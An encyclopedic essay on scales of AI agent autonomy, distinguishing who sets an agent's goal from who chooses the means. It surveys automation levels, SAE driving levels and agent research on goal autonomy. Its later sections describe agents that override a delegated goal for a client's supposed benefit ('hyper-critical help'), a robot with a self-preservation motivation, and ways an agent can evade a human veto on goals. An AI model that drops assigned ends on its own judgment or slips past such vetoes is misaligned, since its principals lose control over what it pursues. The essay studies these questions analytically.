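# Autonomy over ends and autonomy over means in scales of AI agent autonomy

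## Ends, subgoals and means, and what an autonomy level measures

An AI agent is a software system that observes an environment, such as a web browser or a stretch of road, and acts in it to reach a goal. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition describes language models that direct their own processes and tools, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". Both definitions concern an agent's independence in how it does a task, and neither mentions an agent that chooses the task.

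A level scale of autonomy ranks AI systems by how far they act without people. Developers can use one to compare systems, and regulators can use one to decide how much supervision a system needs. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) gives a typical scale with five levels. At level 1, the system only provides information. At level 2, it recommends actions and the user carries them out. At level 3, it acts, but the user must confirm each action first. At level 4, it acts while the user watches and may step in. At level 5, the user "only specifies the task" and the system does everything else.

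Molina bases these levels on a more exact definition, in which an agent is autonomous with respect to a task *T* if it can turn the request for *T* into a sequence of actions ⟨*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ⟩ that fulfils the request, with no help from the user. Autonomy is therefore a relation between an agent and a task, and it can't be measured until there is a task. Molina also measures autonomy by the range of conditions in which the agent still performs well enough. A car that can manage both a clear highway and a crowded city centre has more autonomy than one that can manage only the highway. Neither measure depends on who chose the task.

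That may be harmless for cars, but it is less obviously so for software agents that can take on open-ended work. It also raises the question of whether autonomy scales in general record who sets an agent's goal separately from who chooses how to reach it.

### End, subgoal and means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* uses the example of a cook making a salad to show how "Why?" questions connect the steps of an action. If someone asks the cook why she is chopping hazelnuts, the answer is that she is making a salad. She then slices three persimmons, adds watercress and tosses it all with dressing, at which point she is done.

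An end, or final goal, is the goal an agent pursues that does not serve a further goal of the task. Her end is the salad. A subgoal is a goal that an agent adopts because it helps to reach another goal, and one of hers is having watercress in the house. Her means are everything she uses or does to pursue the end, including the subgoals, the order of the steps, the knife, the trip to the shop and the chopping. Means make sense only because they serve the end. If she obsessively keeps chopping nuts after finishing the salad, the chopping no longer makes sense, however well she does it.

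The definition of an end includes the words "of the task" because goals outside the task don't count. The salad is presumably for a dinner, and the dinner may serve a friendship, but both lie outside the task of making a salad. Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that each art has its own end (health for medicine, a vessel for shipbuilding) and that some arts fall under others, as bridle-making falls under riding. A finished bridle is the end of the bridle-maker's work but only a subgoal for riding. The same goal can therefore be one agent's end and another agent's subgoal, as often happens when one program hands work to another.

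### Three choices that can be handed over

Anyone who delegates a job can hand over up to three choices: what the end is, what counts as reaching it if its description is vague, and how to reach it.

The distinction between choosing an end and choosing the means is at least as old as Aristotle, who argues in Book 3 of the same work that people do not deliberate about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade; each assumes the end and considers how to attain it. If there are several ways, they look for the easiest and best. If there is only one, they work out how to bring it about, then how to bring about whatever that requires, and so on until they reach something they can do now, which they do first. If they find that a necessary step is impossible, for example because they cannot get the money for it, they give up. A programmer would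 recognise this as planning backwards from a goal through a chain of subgoals.

In a University of Chicago dissertation, Jagannathan reads the claim about ends as applying to the doctor *as* a doctor, whose role fixes the end from which deliberation starts. This reading removes most of the difficulty with the claim, which sounds false out of context because people do decide whether to become doctors. Molina's definition has the same structure, with the task *T* in place of the role.

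Philosophers dispute whether anyone can reason about final ends. Kleinig calls it contestable that final ends, unlike means, lie beyond rational deliberation. Callard reads Aristotle as agreeing with Hume that one cannot reason about an end, because the end has to stay fixed during deliberation. An autonomy scale can leave the dispute open, because when a system chooses what to pursue, no person has made that choice, whether the system chose for excellent reasons or almost at random.

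What counts as reaching a vague goal is a separate question, which philosophers came to partly through a problem of translation. Aristotle says that we deliberate about, literally, "what is for the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, separates two things this phrase can cover. One is a means that causes a result settled beforehand, as a cloak keeps someone warm. The other is a constituent of the end, something whose existence already counts as realising the end, in part or in whole. Suppose the cook's host had asked only for "something nice to start with". Deciding on a persimmon salad would settle what the nice starter is going to be, rather than cause it in the way that buying watercress helps to cause a salad.

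Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specifying an end as relating a vaguer end to a more definite one, and distinguishes it from applying a rule and from working out means. His earlier Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), gives a standard for doing this well, which is to choose the specification that best fits all of one's other ends. Specifying a vague goal therefore means deciding what counts as reaching it, a step between choosing the end and choosing the means.

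Making an end specific enough to act on can be most of the work in a project. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, takes the case of Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s on which government bodies and the contractor Matra spent about half a billion francs. Aramis was meant to be a kind of programmable metro seat. A passenger would enter a destination and travel there without changes or stops. Millgram's reply to "build it" is "build what?", because nobody could yet have asked a supplier to bid on a part. Everyone had the end, but it was still too indefinite to find means for.

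Specification can also greatly change what a person is pursuing. Jagannathan retells Richardson's case of Charlene, a student who hopes to become surgeon-general. She discovers that she would have to cheat in organic chemistry to have any chance of entering medical school, does not want to join a profession on those terms, and settles on law. If her more general end was something like a fulfilling career, that end stayed the same even though almost everything a bystander would call her goal changed. An agent told to find someone a fulfilling career could likewise switch from medicine to law without departing from its assigned end.

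Jagannathan does not think specification is what Aristotle meant. One objection is that Charlene has not yet decided on anything to *do*, because becoming a lawyer is not an action she can start this afternoon. This may well be right about Aristotle. It is also a reason to separate specification from means when classifying delegated choices, since whoever has made a vague goal specific must still find the actions that achieve it.

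Molina's account combines autonomy over ends and autonomy over means in a single measure. It describes an "abstraction gap" between a user's request, such as "take me to the airport", and the acceleration, braking and steering that carry it out. The wider the gap, the more translation the user delegates. A thermostat set to 21 °C has hardly any gap, because it only compares two temperatures and switches the heater on or off. The gap is a useful measure of how much an agent has to work out, but it also widens when a passenger says "take me somewhere good for lunch". Most of the extra work in that case is specifying the destination, not driving.

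Autonomy over means is freedom to choose subgoals and actions for an end that someone else has set, while autonomy over ends is freedom to choose, replace or drop the end itself. Freedom in how to specify a goal falls between the two, and a scale can easily count it as either or leave it out.

### Who can set an agent's goal

At least five parties can supply an agent with a goal.

- The developer does so through training, by rewarding some behaviour and not other behaviour, and through built-in rules. Molina gives the example of safety objectives and social norms that a developer includes permanently.
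- The deploying company may add goals of its own. A bank that runs its help desk on another firm's model can instruct it to deal with account questions and nothing else.
- The user makes the request of the moment, as a passenger does by naming a destination.
- Another AI agent can stand in the user's place. Molina splits a self-driving car into a route planner and a driving controller: the planner sends the controller the trajectories and speeds it wants, and from the controller's side the planner simply is the user.
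- The agent itself can pick a goal, if the others leave it room to. Researchers call an agent built to generate and select its own goals *autotelic*.

A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts and who may set its goal. Economists have long used the word for the party that delegates. An agent can have more than one principal, and most deployed agents probably have goals from several at once.

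The goals can conflict. In Molina's example, a passenger cannot get an autonomous car to ignore traffic laws, because the request goes against what the paper calls the system's own goals. These goals are the system's own only in the sense that the developer built them into it. A car that refuses the passenger is obeying the developer instead, so the refusal is not evidence that the car has autonomy over ends.

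When an agent receives an end from another agent, one also has to trace that end back to its origin to find out who set it. The driving controller receives its end from the planner, which is a machine, but the planner was working towards the passenger's destination. If the planner had picked the destination itself, the controller's inputs would have been the same.

### Agent A and Agent B

Two invented cases make the distinction easier to test.

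A user tells Agent A to write a report on a given subject. Agent A chooses its sources, tools, order of work and wording, and nobody reviews the work until the report is delivered.

A user gives Agent B a budget and tells it to spend the money on whatever it finds worthwhile. Agent B chooses a goal, but a person must approve every action before it happens, including each email and payment.

| | The agent acts unsupervised | A person approves each action |
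|---|---|---|
| **Someone else sets the end** | Agent A: writes a report on the subject its user gave it | An agent with the same report to write, and a person who approves every search and every draft |
| **The agent picks its own end** | An agent with the same free budget, and nobody who approves its spending | Agent B: spends a budget on what it finds worthwhile, one approved action at a time |

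Agent A has autonomy over means and none over ends. Agent B is close to the reverse. The person who approves B's actions can refuse a payment, and enough refusals would end a project, but B chose that project and will choose the next one. B settles nearly everything that a principal normally settles, even if "something worthwhile" counts as a very vague assigned goal. The table has no column for specification, though Agent A also does some of it when it decides how long and thorough a report on the subject should be.

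Which of the two agents is more autonomous depends on what the autonomy is over, and a single number cannot specify that. A narrower question is more useful and works on any level scale: *if only the source of the goal changes, does the level change?* The agent's tools, skill and supervision stay the same, and so does the goal itself. For Agent A, this means imagining that it writes the same report, equally unsupervised, on a subject it picked for itself.

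On Molina's scale, Agent A is at level 5 because its user specified a task and then did not intervene. Agent B is at level 3 because each of its actions needs confirmation. Agent B ranks two levels lower even though it decided what the money was for, while Agent A wrote what it was told to write.

Changing only the source of A's goal does not move A to another level. If another program had assigned the report, A would still be at level 5, because Molina allows the user to be a machine. If A had picked the subject itself, no level would fit, because even the top one has a user who specifies the task. An evaluator would have to leave A ungraded or grade it at level 5, and the level 5 grade would not show that A had picked its own subject.

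Molina treats initiative as separate from autonomy. The paper lists proactivity, which means taking the initiative instead of only reacting to instructions, among the "other properties" of intelligent systems, and it assigns proactivity no levels. Lassiter and Bent make a similar distinction. Their survey treats autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions of an agent, and it includes forming objectives, along with understanding and achieving them, under goal-directed behaviour.

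Molina assumes from the outset that a user defines the tasks, which is reasonable for a thermostat or a taxi. But it would be a mistake to take "fully autonomous" at level 5 to mean that the agent decides everything, or to take a level 3 grade as assurance that a person chose what the agent is trying to do.

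## Automation and self-driving scales, where people set the goal

Engineers were writing scales of automation decades before today's AI agents, and later AI frameworks borrowed from them. A ten-level list from 1978 for remotely operated undersea machines and the six levels of driving automation were especially influential. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to AI agents. Researchers at Google DeepMind, however, presented their own levels as a departure from earlier automation scales.

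### Ten levels of sharing a job

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of such machines in underwater search, object recovery and manipulation. No robot of the time could do this work alone, so the practical problem was how much of it to give a computer.

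Their answer included a list of ten levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated it roughly as follows:

1. The human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
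6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if the human asks.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT worked out a program for a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still attached and the arm turned it again. On the ten-level scale, a level 2 computer given this job might list several ways to grip the nut, a level 5 computer would propose one and wait for approval, and a level 7 computer would remove the nut and then report that it had done so. The job is the same at each level, and a computer can't list alternatives until someone has told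 it what the job is.

Level 10 is less clear, because deciding "everything" might include deciding whether to remove nuts at all. Under the more specific 1978 wording, the computer does the whole job if it decides that the job should be done. It can decline a job, which is a limited form of autonomy over ends, but the wording doesn't include choosing a different one. The computer has this power only at the level where it has also taken over everything else, so the scale has no level for a machine that may refuse jobs but needs approval for each movement.

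Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension by dividing a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting) and rating the automation of each one separately. For example, an undersea robotic arm might find nuts with its camera and estimate how corroded they are, after which a person chooses the tool and the computer moves the arm. A single rating would not show that division of work. The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what the human operator does as well as replacing some of it.

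None of the four functions involves choosing the goal. The closest is "deciding", which means selecting an action based on the information, for an operator who already wants something done. The model therefore describes autonomy over means in more detail than the ten levels did, but it still doesn't cover who chose the goal. Adding dimensions to a scale fills that gap only if one of them concerns the goal.

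### The six levels of driving automation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, deals with the goal more explicitly. SAE International is a standards organisation for the vehicle industries. The levels in phrases such as "Level 4 self-driving" come from J3016, although the document avoids the term "self-driving".

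J3016 divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is planning the trip, including whether, when and where to go and which route to take. Tactical effort is handling the car in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering and braking. The levels concern only what J3016 calls the *dynamic driving task*, which covers tactical and operational effort, "excluding the strategic functions such as trip scheduling and selection of destinations and waypoints".

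The levels then depend on who does which part of that task, and under what conditions:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Taking over when something fails | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| **1** | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| **2** | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
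| **3** | System | System | User, when alerted | Limited |
| **4** | System | System | System | Limited |
| **5** | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could drive |

At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, even in a car with automatic emergency braking, because a momentary intervention doesn't count as driving. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front while the driver steers, is Level 1. A Level 2 feature both steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

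From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is switched on. A Level 3 feature for traffic jams may still prompt the user to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. A Level 4 system doesn't need a user who is ready to take over. If it fails, it might turn on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder and park. Level 5 removes the limits on roads, weather and time of day. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the levels from the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The guide puts Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4.

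J3016's summary of the levels mentions the destination only in a footnote, which excludes it from the driving task. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), part of a European taxonomy of automated mobility, presents this exclusion as the current consensus. The latest edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026 with new short descriptions of the levels. Level 5, for example, is now automated driving "under all conditions in which humans can drive". The levels still depend on the roles of the user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle in the driving task.

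The boundary of J3016's levels does not quite match the one between ends and means. A trip's destination is normally an end and its route is a means, but both count as strategic and fall outside the levels. Route-planning software can therefore gain a good deal of autonomy over means without changing a car's level.

### One trip at Levels 2, 4 and 5

Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister in a village. The trip starts on city streets, continues on a motorway and ends on country roads.

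Her first car has a Level 2 motorway feature. She drives through the city herself and switches the feature on when she joins the motorway. The feature keeps the car in its lane and at a suitable distance from other traffic, but she is still the driver and watches the road throughout. The car had no part in her choice to visit her sister.

Her second car has a Level 4 motorway feature. Once it is on, she is a passenger and can sleep. The car may alert her as the motorway ends so she can drive the last few miles, and if she sleeps through the alert, it will stop safely. If she had booked a Level 4 robotaxi that operates only in the city, the company might have turned down the trip because the village was too far out. The company would have limited where she could go without choosing another destination for her.

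The third car is Level 5. In J3016's example of such a vehicle, the user "simply inputs a destination". She types in her sister's address, and the car does all the driving.

She does most of the driving on the first trip and none on the third, but she chooses the destination every time. Now suppose the Level 5 car decides, without being asked, that she ought to see her sister, and takes her there by the same roads at the same speed. Most passengers would think something important had changed, but the car would still be Level 5, because J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the task that its levels measure.

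J3016 notes that in a fleet of driverless taxis or delivery vehicles, timing, routes and "even destination selection" may be automatic, in accordance with purposes that the dispatcher defines. An empty taxi might drive to the railway station because software predicts demand there. Reaching the station is then a subgoal of the fleet operator's end, which is presumably to carry paying passengers. Whether a car that selects its own destination has autonomy over ends therefore depends on what the destination is for.

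In J3016, SAE International recommends against the word "autonomous", partly because autonomy in law means self-government and even the most advanced driving systems "obey the commands of users". The document's levels explicitly measure automation, so using them to measure autonomy in general can cause confusion.

### Assigned goals in ALFUS

Military and civilian agencies also needed common terms for buying and testing robots. The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) came from a working group convened around NIST, the US standards institute, with contributors from the armed forces, the Department of Energy and companies such as Boeing. It covers unmanned systems in general, including ground robots and search-and-rescue machines.

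ALFUS essentially defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act to achieve goals assigned by its human operator. The assigned goal is part of this definition, whereas J3016 leaves the destination outside the task it grades. Under ALFUS, a robot that stopped searching for survivors and began mapping the building because it preferred to would not gain autonomy, since it would no longer be pursuing an assigned goal.

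The framework assesses a system on three dimensions, which RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* lists as mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Searching a collapsed building is a more complex mission than driving along a corridor, and rubble is a more complex environment than a clean floor. A robot that needs less help has more human independence. Under the definition above, this can only mean independence in carrying out the mission that the operator assigned, not in choosing it.

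### Machines with one purpose and agents with many

Leaving out the source of the goal made sense for these machines because their possible goals vary little. A buyer knows what an undersea arm or a car is for, and a car's goals differ only in the destination. The danger a car poses to a cyclist depends on how well it drives and hardly at all on whether the passenger is going to work or to a wedding. One of J3016's stated purposes was to clarify what role, if any, the human driver has while the system is on, and the levels do this well without specifying the destination.

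Self-driving cars also need very little specification, because a street address settles what counts as arriving. Requests to AI agents are rarely that definite. Someone who asks an agent to "improve our customer service" leaves it to decide whether that means faster replies, fewer complaints or larger refunds. If an evaluator applies the driving levels to this agent, the user seems to have "input a destination" and the agent seems only to be driving there, even though the agent chose much of the goal itself.

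A general-purpose agent's goal also affects which of its actions are dangerous. The agent can use the same browser, email account and payment card to book a holiday or to harass a stranger. Its supervisor would therefore want to know who chose the goal as well as whether anybody checks the steps.

One could object that a scale has to leave something out, and that a separate document can record who sets the goals. J3016 partly supports this. It treats a system's role and the conditions in which it works as independent, and says that it combines them into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a system at Levels 1 to 4 must therefore give the conditions as well as the level. An evaluator could add the source of the goal in the same way. The omission does harm mainly when people report the level alone, as they tend to do with "Level 4".

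### Agents A and B on the older scales

Agent A, which writes a report on an assigned subject without supervision, is at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale, depending on how much it tells its user about the work. Agent B, which chooses its own project but needs approval for every action, is at level 5. On the four functions, both agents gather and analyse information themselves, but only Agent B needs a person to approve its decisions before it acts on them.

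The driving levels fit the two agents less well. Agent A resembles a Level 4 system, or a Level 5 one if it can handle any subject that a skilled person could. Agent B has no real counterpart, because even a Level 2 driver does not approve each turn of the wheel beforehand. Its need for constant supervision puts it at Level 2 at most. J3016 also cautions that its levels are categories and that a higher number does not mean a better or more sophisticated system, though people often ignore this. In ALFUS, Agent A has high human independence and Agent B has little.

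If Agent A picks its own subject and writes the same report, its level on the first two scales does not change. ALFUS has the same problem as Molina's scale because its definition of autonomy assumes that someone has assigned the goal.

An evaluator could still use the ten levels to record the difference by applying them to the decision about which end to pursue, which would reverse the ranking of the two agents. Agent A would be at level 1, because its user decided alone. Agent B would be near the top, because it chose a project without offering anyone alternatives or waiting for approval.

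## Agent research that made goal choice the mark of autonomy

Undersea arms and self-driving cars get their goals from people, so the engineers who graded their autonomy had little reason to ask where a goal came from. This question mattered more to researchers who built software agents in the 1990s, because one program in their systems could give a goal to another, which could pass it on. Some of them concluded that an agent is autonomous only if it can choose goals, which they distinguished from acting without help.

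### Coffee cups, robots and motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, objected that their colleagues were using "agent" and "autonomous agent" interchangeably. They separated the two with definitions in Z, a notation from set theory for specifying software. Each definition adds something to the one before:

- An *object* has a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes, which are features that something could perceive.
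- An *agent* is an object with at least one goal. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning any desire or preference that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

To count as an agent, an object only has to serve someone's goal. It doesn't need to have a goal in any psychological sense. A coffee cup on a table is an object. When someone fills it, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, and it becomes a mere object again when it no longer serves anybody's purpose. A waiter who sees a half-full cup as a customer's agent will leave it on the table, while one who sees a mere object may clear it away.

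A cup can't generate a goal, so an agent has to give it one. That agent may have got the goal from another agent, but the chain has to start with an agent that generates its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno introduced motivations to stop this regress. A motivation differs from a goal because it doesn't describe a state of affairs. In their example, greed is a motivation that may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank.

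Luck and d'Inverno's fullest example is a robot on a car production line. Its motivations are achievement (defined in terms of fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (which concerns its power level) and self-preservation (which concerns avoiding breakdowns). Normally the robot generates goals of attaching tyres and pursues them through subgoals. When its power runs low, it may replace the tyre goal with a goal of recharging. If it has worked so long that it might overheat, it can generate a goal of pausing. They consider the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

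The formal model also shows how motivations affect behaviour. An ordinary agent selects its actions with a fixed function:

actions = *f*(goals, perceptions, environment)

In an autonomous agent, the current motivations *m* determine which function applies:

actions = *f*ₘ(goals, perceptions, environment)

If *m* changes, the agent may act differently even if its goal and surroundings stay the same, and it may also generate a new goal. The 1995 paper doesn't specify exactly how goals arise from motivations. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe later gave each motivation a strength, which can be constant or variable. Hunger, for example, increases while an agent goes without food and decreases when it eats.

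None of these definitions includes supervision. Under them, Agent A is an agent but not an autonomous one, because its user chose its subject. Agent B is autonomous as long as some preference of its own leads it to find one project more worthwhile than another, even though a person approves every payment. On Molina's levels and the ten levels of automation, Agent A ranks higher than Agent B.

Autonomy in this framework also has no degrees, because an agent either can generate goals or can't. Luck and colleagues acknowledged that much practical work treats autonomy as independence from others, which does come in degrees, and they accepted this as a useful approximation. They still distinguished the two, because an agent that needs help to reach a goal it chose is less independent but remains autonomous.

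### Autonomous from whom, and about what

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation between an agent and what it is autonomous from, such as the stimuli around it or another agent. Castelfranchi distinguishes executive autonomy from motivational autonomy and asks what an agent's design must include for it to control its own beliefs and goals. One requirement is that others can't change its beliefs with promises or threats. For example, a bribe may get someone to say that it is raining, but not to believe it.

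Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003), in *From Automaticity to Autonomy*, define autonomy as a three-place relation in which *x* is autonomous about *μ* with respect to *y*. An agent with executive autonomy can choose its means but not its goals, while an agent with goal autonomy can set its goals. The three-place form is useful when an agent has several principals. If an agent's user lets it pick its own sources but the company that deployed it permits only certain databases, the agent is autonomous about sources with respect to the user and much less so with respect to the company.

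Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, compares the two accounts. Luck and d'Inverno's is *global*, because it applies to the whole agent, and *nonsocial*, because it can describe an agent without mentioning anyone else. Castelfranchi and Falcone's is *social*, because it always refers to a second agent. Sanchis's own agent was autonomous only in its movements. It travelled between Linux computers, collected the names of the people logged in to each one and emailed them to its user. It had no choice about what to collect, but it could choose, partly at random, whether to follow a circular route, jump to a random machine or stop, and this little randomness was enough to give it autonomy over means.

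Delegation was where Falcone and Castelfranchi worked out the means in most detail. In 1999, Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, defined a task as a pair *τ* = (*α*, *g*), where *α* is an action and *g* is the state it should produce. The client can specify *α* completely, which leaves the agent nothing to do but carry it out, or can specify only *g* and leave the plan to the agent. They distinguish three kinds of autonomy accordingly:

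| Kind | What the agent may decide | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive** | How to carry out a plan that someone else has fully specified | Yes | Hardly, since a person approves each action |
| **Planning** | Which plan to use for a delegated goal | Yes | It proposes plans, but for its own goal |
| **Goal** | Which goals to have | No | Yes |

"Executive" is narrower here than in the 2003 account, where it covers freedom over means in general. Agent B has the third kind of autonomy but very little of the first, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent with the third kind also has the first two.

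Falcone and Castelfranchi then set goal autonomy aside and ask how far an agent may depart from a request while still trying to help. Suppose a client asks an agent to book the 9:05 train to Lyon for a meeting. In *literal help*, the agent books that train. In *overhelp*, it also books the journey home. In *critical help*, it learns of a strike and books a coach instead, which changes the action but still gets the client to Lyon. In *hyper-critical help*, it notices that the meeting clashes with the client's hospital appointment and books nothing. Here the agent acts on an interest the client had not considered, and it neither performs the delegated action nor fully achieves the delegated result.

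The first three are plainly choices about means, apart from the extra ticket home. Hyper-critical help is much harder to classify, because the agent drops the end it was given but does so for the client's sake. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect the client to welcome most initiatives of this sort, and they call the remaining disputes *collaborative conflicts*. They also acknowledge that a more intelligent and autonomous agent is less likely to do exactly what the client expected. That is still a problem for a client who did want to go to Lyon, even if the agent meant well.

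An agent with goal autonomy can still take orders. In lecture slides from 2011, Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, defines goal adoption as follows:

Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

An agent *x* adopts a goal *p* from *y* when *x* has the goal because, and for as long as, *x* believes that *y* has it. An autonomous *x* also needs a motive for adopting the goal. The motive can be altruism, a shared purpose or private advantage. Adam Smith's butcher, for example, provides dinner out of regard for his own interest.

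This complicates the test of changing only the source of a goal. If Agent A could have refused the report and accepted it for reasons of its own, it had autonomy over ends even though the end was assigned. An overseer would probably want to know both the source of the present goal, which is a fact about one task, and whether the agent is free to refuse or replace that goal, which is a fact about the agent. In a commentary that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) collected in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, Castelfranchi contrasts a system that has its own internal motives with one that executes orders and adapts only its timing and means.

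### Changing the goal when the plan fails

The work on motivations was mostly theory. Another group of researchers built agents that change their goals during a task, and called the field *goal reasoning*. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, gives the example of the United States, which pursued peace with the Axis powers until the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. The attack led it to change its objective, whereas replanning alone would have meant looking for another way to keep the peace.

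*Goal-driven autonomy* is a model of how an agent can do this. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, used it to build ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which combines planning with components that monitor the environment, explain surprises, generate goals and manage them. To see how the parts fit together, suppose the agent controls a cargo ship.

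1. The planner breaks the task "deliver the cargo" into smaller tasks until it reaches actions that the ship can perform. The plan also yields expectations, such as that the ship will be undamaged at noon.
2. At noon the hull is leaking. The agent detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes.
3. It looks for a cause that it can't see directly and settles on a mine.
4. It formulates a new goal, which is to warn other ships about the minefield.
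5. It now has two goals and must decide which comes first. It ranks the warning above the delivery and plans again.

ARTUE formulates its goals with rules that its developers wrote. In step 4, the rule might be that if something endangers other vessels, the agent should adopt the goal of removing the danger or warning them. The developers did not know that there would be a mine, but they had already decided what kind of goal the agent should pursue if it met one.

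Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE on scenarios in the TAO Sandbox, a Navy training simulation. They found that it performed well in a complex environment and that each component contributed to the result. In later experiments, the same researchers compared an agent that could change its goal with one that planned only once and one that replanned for its original goal. The agent that could change its goal did best. The replanning agent could already choose its means, so the comparison suggests that freedom to change the goal can further improve performance.

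The researchers measured every agent's performance by the same standards, so a new goal helped only if it led to a better score. In one sense, an agent that changed its goal replaced its end, but in another it found a better subgoal for an end the researchers already had in mind. Similarly, an employee who leaves her project to deal with a fire is doing something her manager never assigned but would want her to do.

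Such an agent depends heavily on its explanations. If the ship hit a rock but the agent concludes that it hit a mine, the agent will pursue a goal suited to the wrong situation. In *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder examine how an agent should define the expectations it checks its progress against, an earlier step at which it can fail. An agent can miss real problems if it expects too little, or keep finding reasons to change its goal if it expects too much. They attribute the growing interest in goal reasoning partly to concern about the safety of agents, and Aha likewise recommends the subject to AI safety researchers.

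### Agents that set themselves problems

ARTUE starts with a goal and changes it when something unexpected happens, whereas an autotelic agent has to come up with goals even when nothing unexpected has happened. The standard account of autotelic agents is Colas and colleagues' survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function and the agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. An autotelic agent learns the same way, except that it generates the goals it practises on and rewards itself for reaching them.

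The survey treats a goal as a pair *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* represents the goal, for example as a target position for a robot's hand or as a sentence, and *R* is a function that scores how far the agent has achieved it. The agent generates candidate goals, selects one, tries to reach it, scores the attempt with *R* and updates its behaviour before selecting again.

Selection needs some standard, and a common one is *learning progress*, which is the change in how often the agent succeeds. Imagine a robot arm in a kitchen with three goals to choose from:

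| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Stack two cups | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Juggle three eggs | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The arm will spend most of its time on the cups, because it has almost mastered the drawer and is making no progress with the eggs. Once it can stack cups reliably, its progress on them falls towards zero and it moves on to something else without anyone telling it to.

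People can influence such an agent much more easily when its goals are sentences. In IMAGINE, which Colas and colleagues built in 2020, a simulated partner describes in simple language what the agent has just done. The agent keeps these descriptions as goals and recombines their words into goals that nobody has described. Language models have since made longer and more varied lists of goals practical. MAGELLAN, which Gaven and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a language-model agent to predict its own learning progress. The agent can estimate its progress on a goal it has barely tried from its progress on goals with similar meanings, which is important when there are too many goals to test one by one. Researchers have also begun to run language-model agents without giving them a task.

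A person can intervene at several points in the selection loop. Adding "wash the cups" to the list gives the arm a goal it might never have generated. Ranking that goal highly makes the arm more likely to practise it, though perhaps not for long if learning progress still affects selection. A veto removes a goal such as "heat the oil" before the arm acts on it. In each case the person supervises ends, whereas Agent B's supervisor approves actions. A person who vetoes goals may have far less to review than one who approves every movement, and can let the arm work out how to stack the cups.

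This method is weak because the person's veto controls only which goal *z* the agent pursues, while the agent applies the scoring function *R* that specifies what counts as achieving it. "Tidy the kitchen" may sound harmless, but the scoring function determines whether a kitchen with all its food in the bin counts as tidy. Vetoing one goal also doesn't rule out related ones, so an agent forbidden to "open the medicine cabinet" could still choose to "find out what is in every cupboard".

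### When the designer writes the motivations

An obvious objection to all these systems is that if a designer writes an agent's motivations, the designer seems to be the source of its ends, and the agent only works out the details. The objection is especially plausible for the tyre robot, because its motivation of achievement is "defined in terms of" fixing tyres, which is exactly what the factory wants from it. Very little would be lost by dropping the word "motivation" and saying that the factory gave the robot an end.

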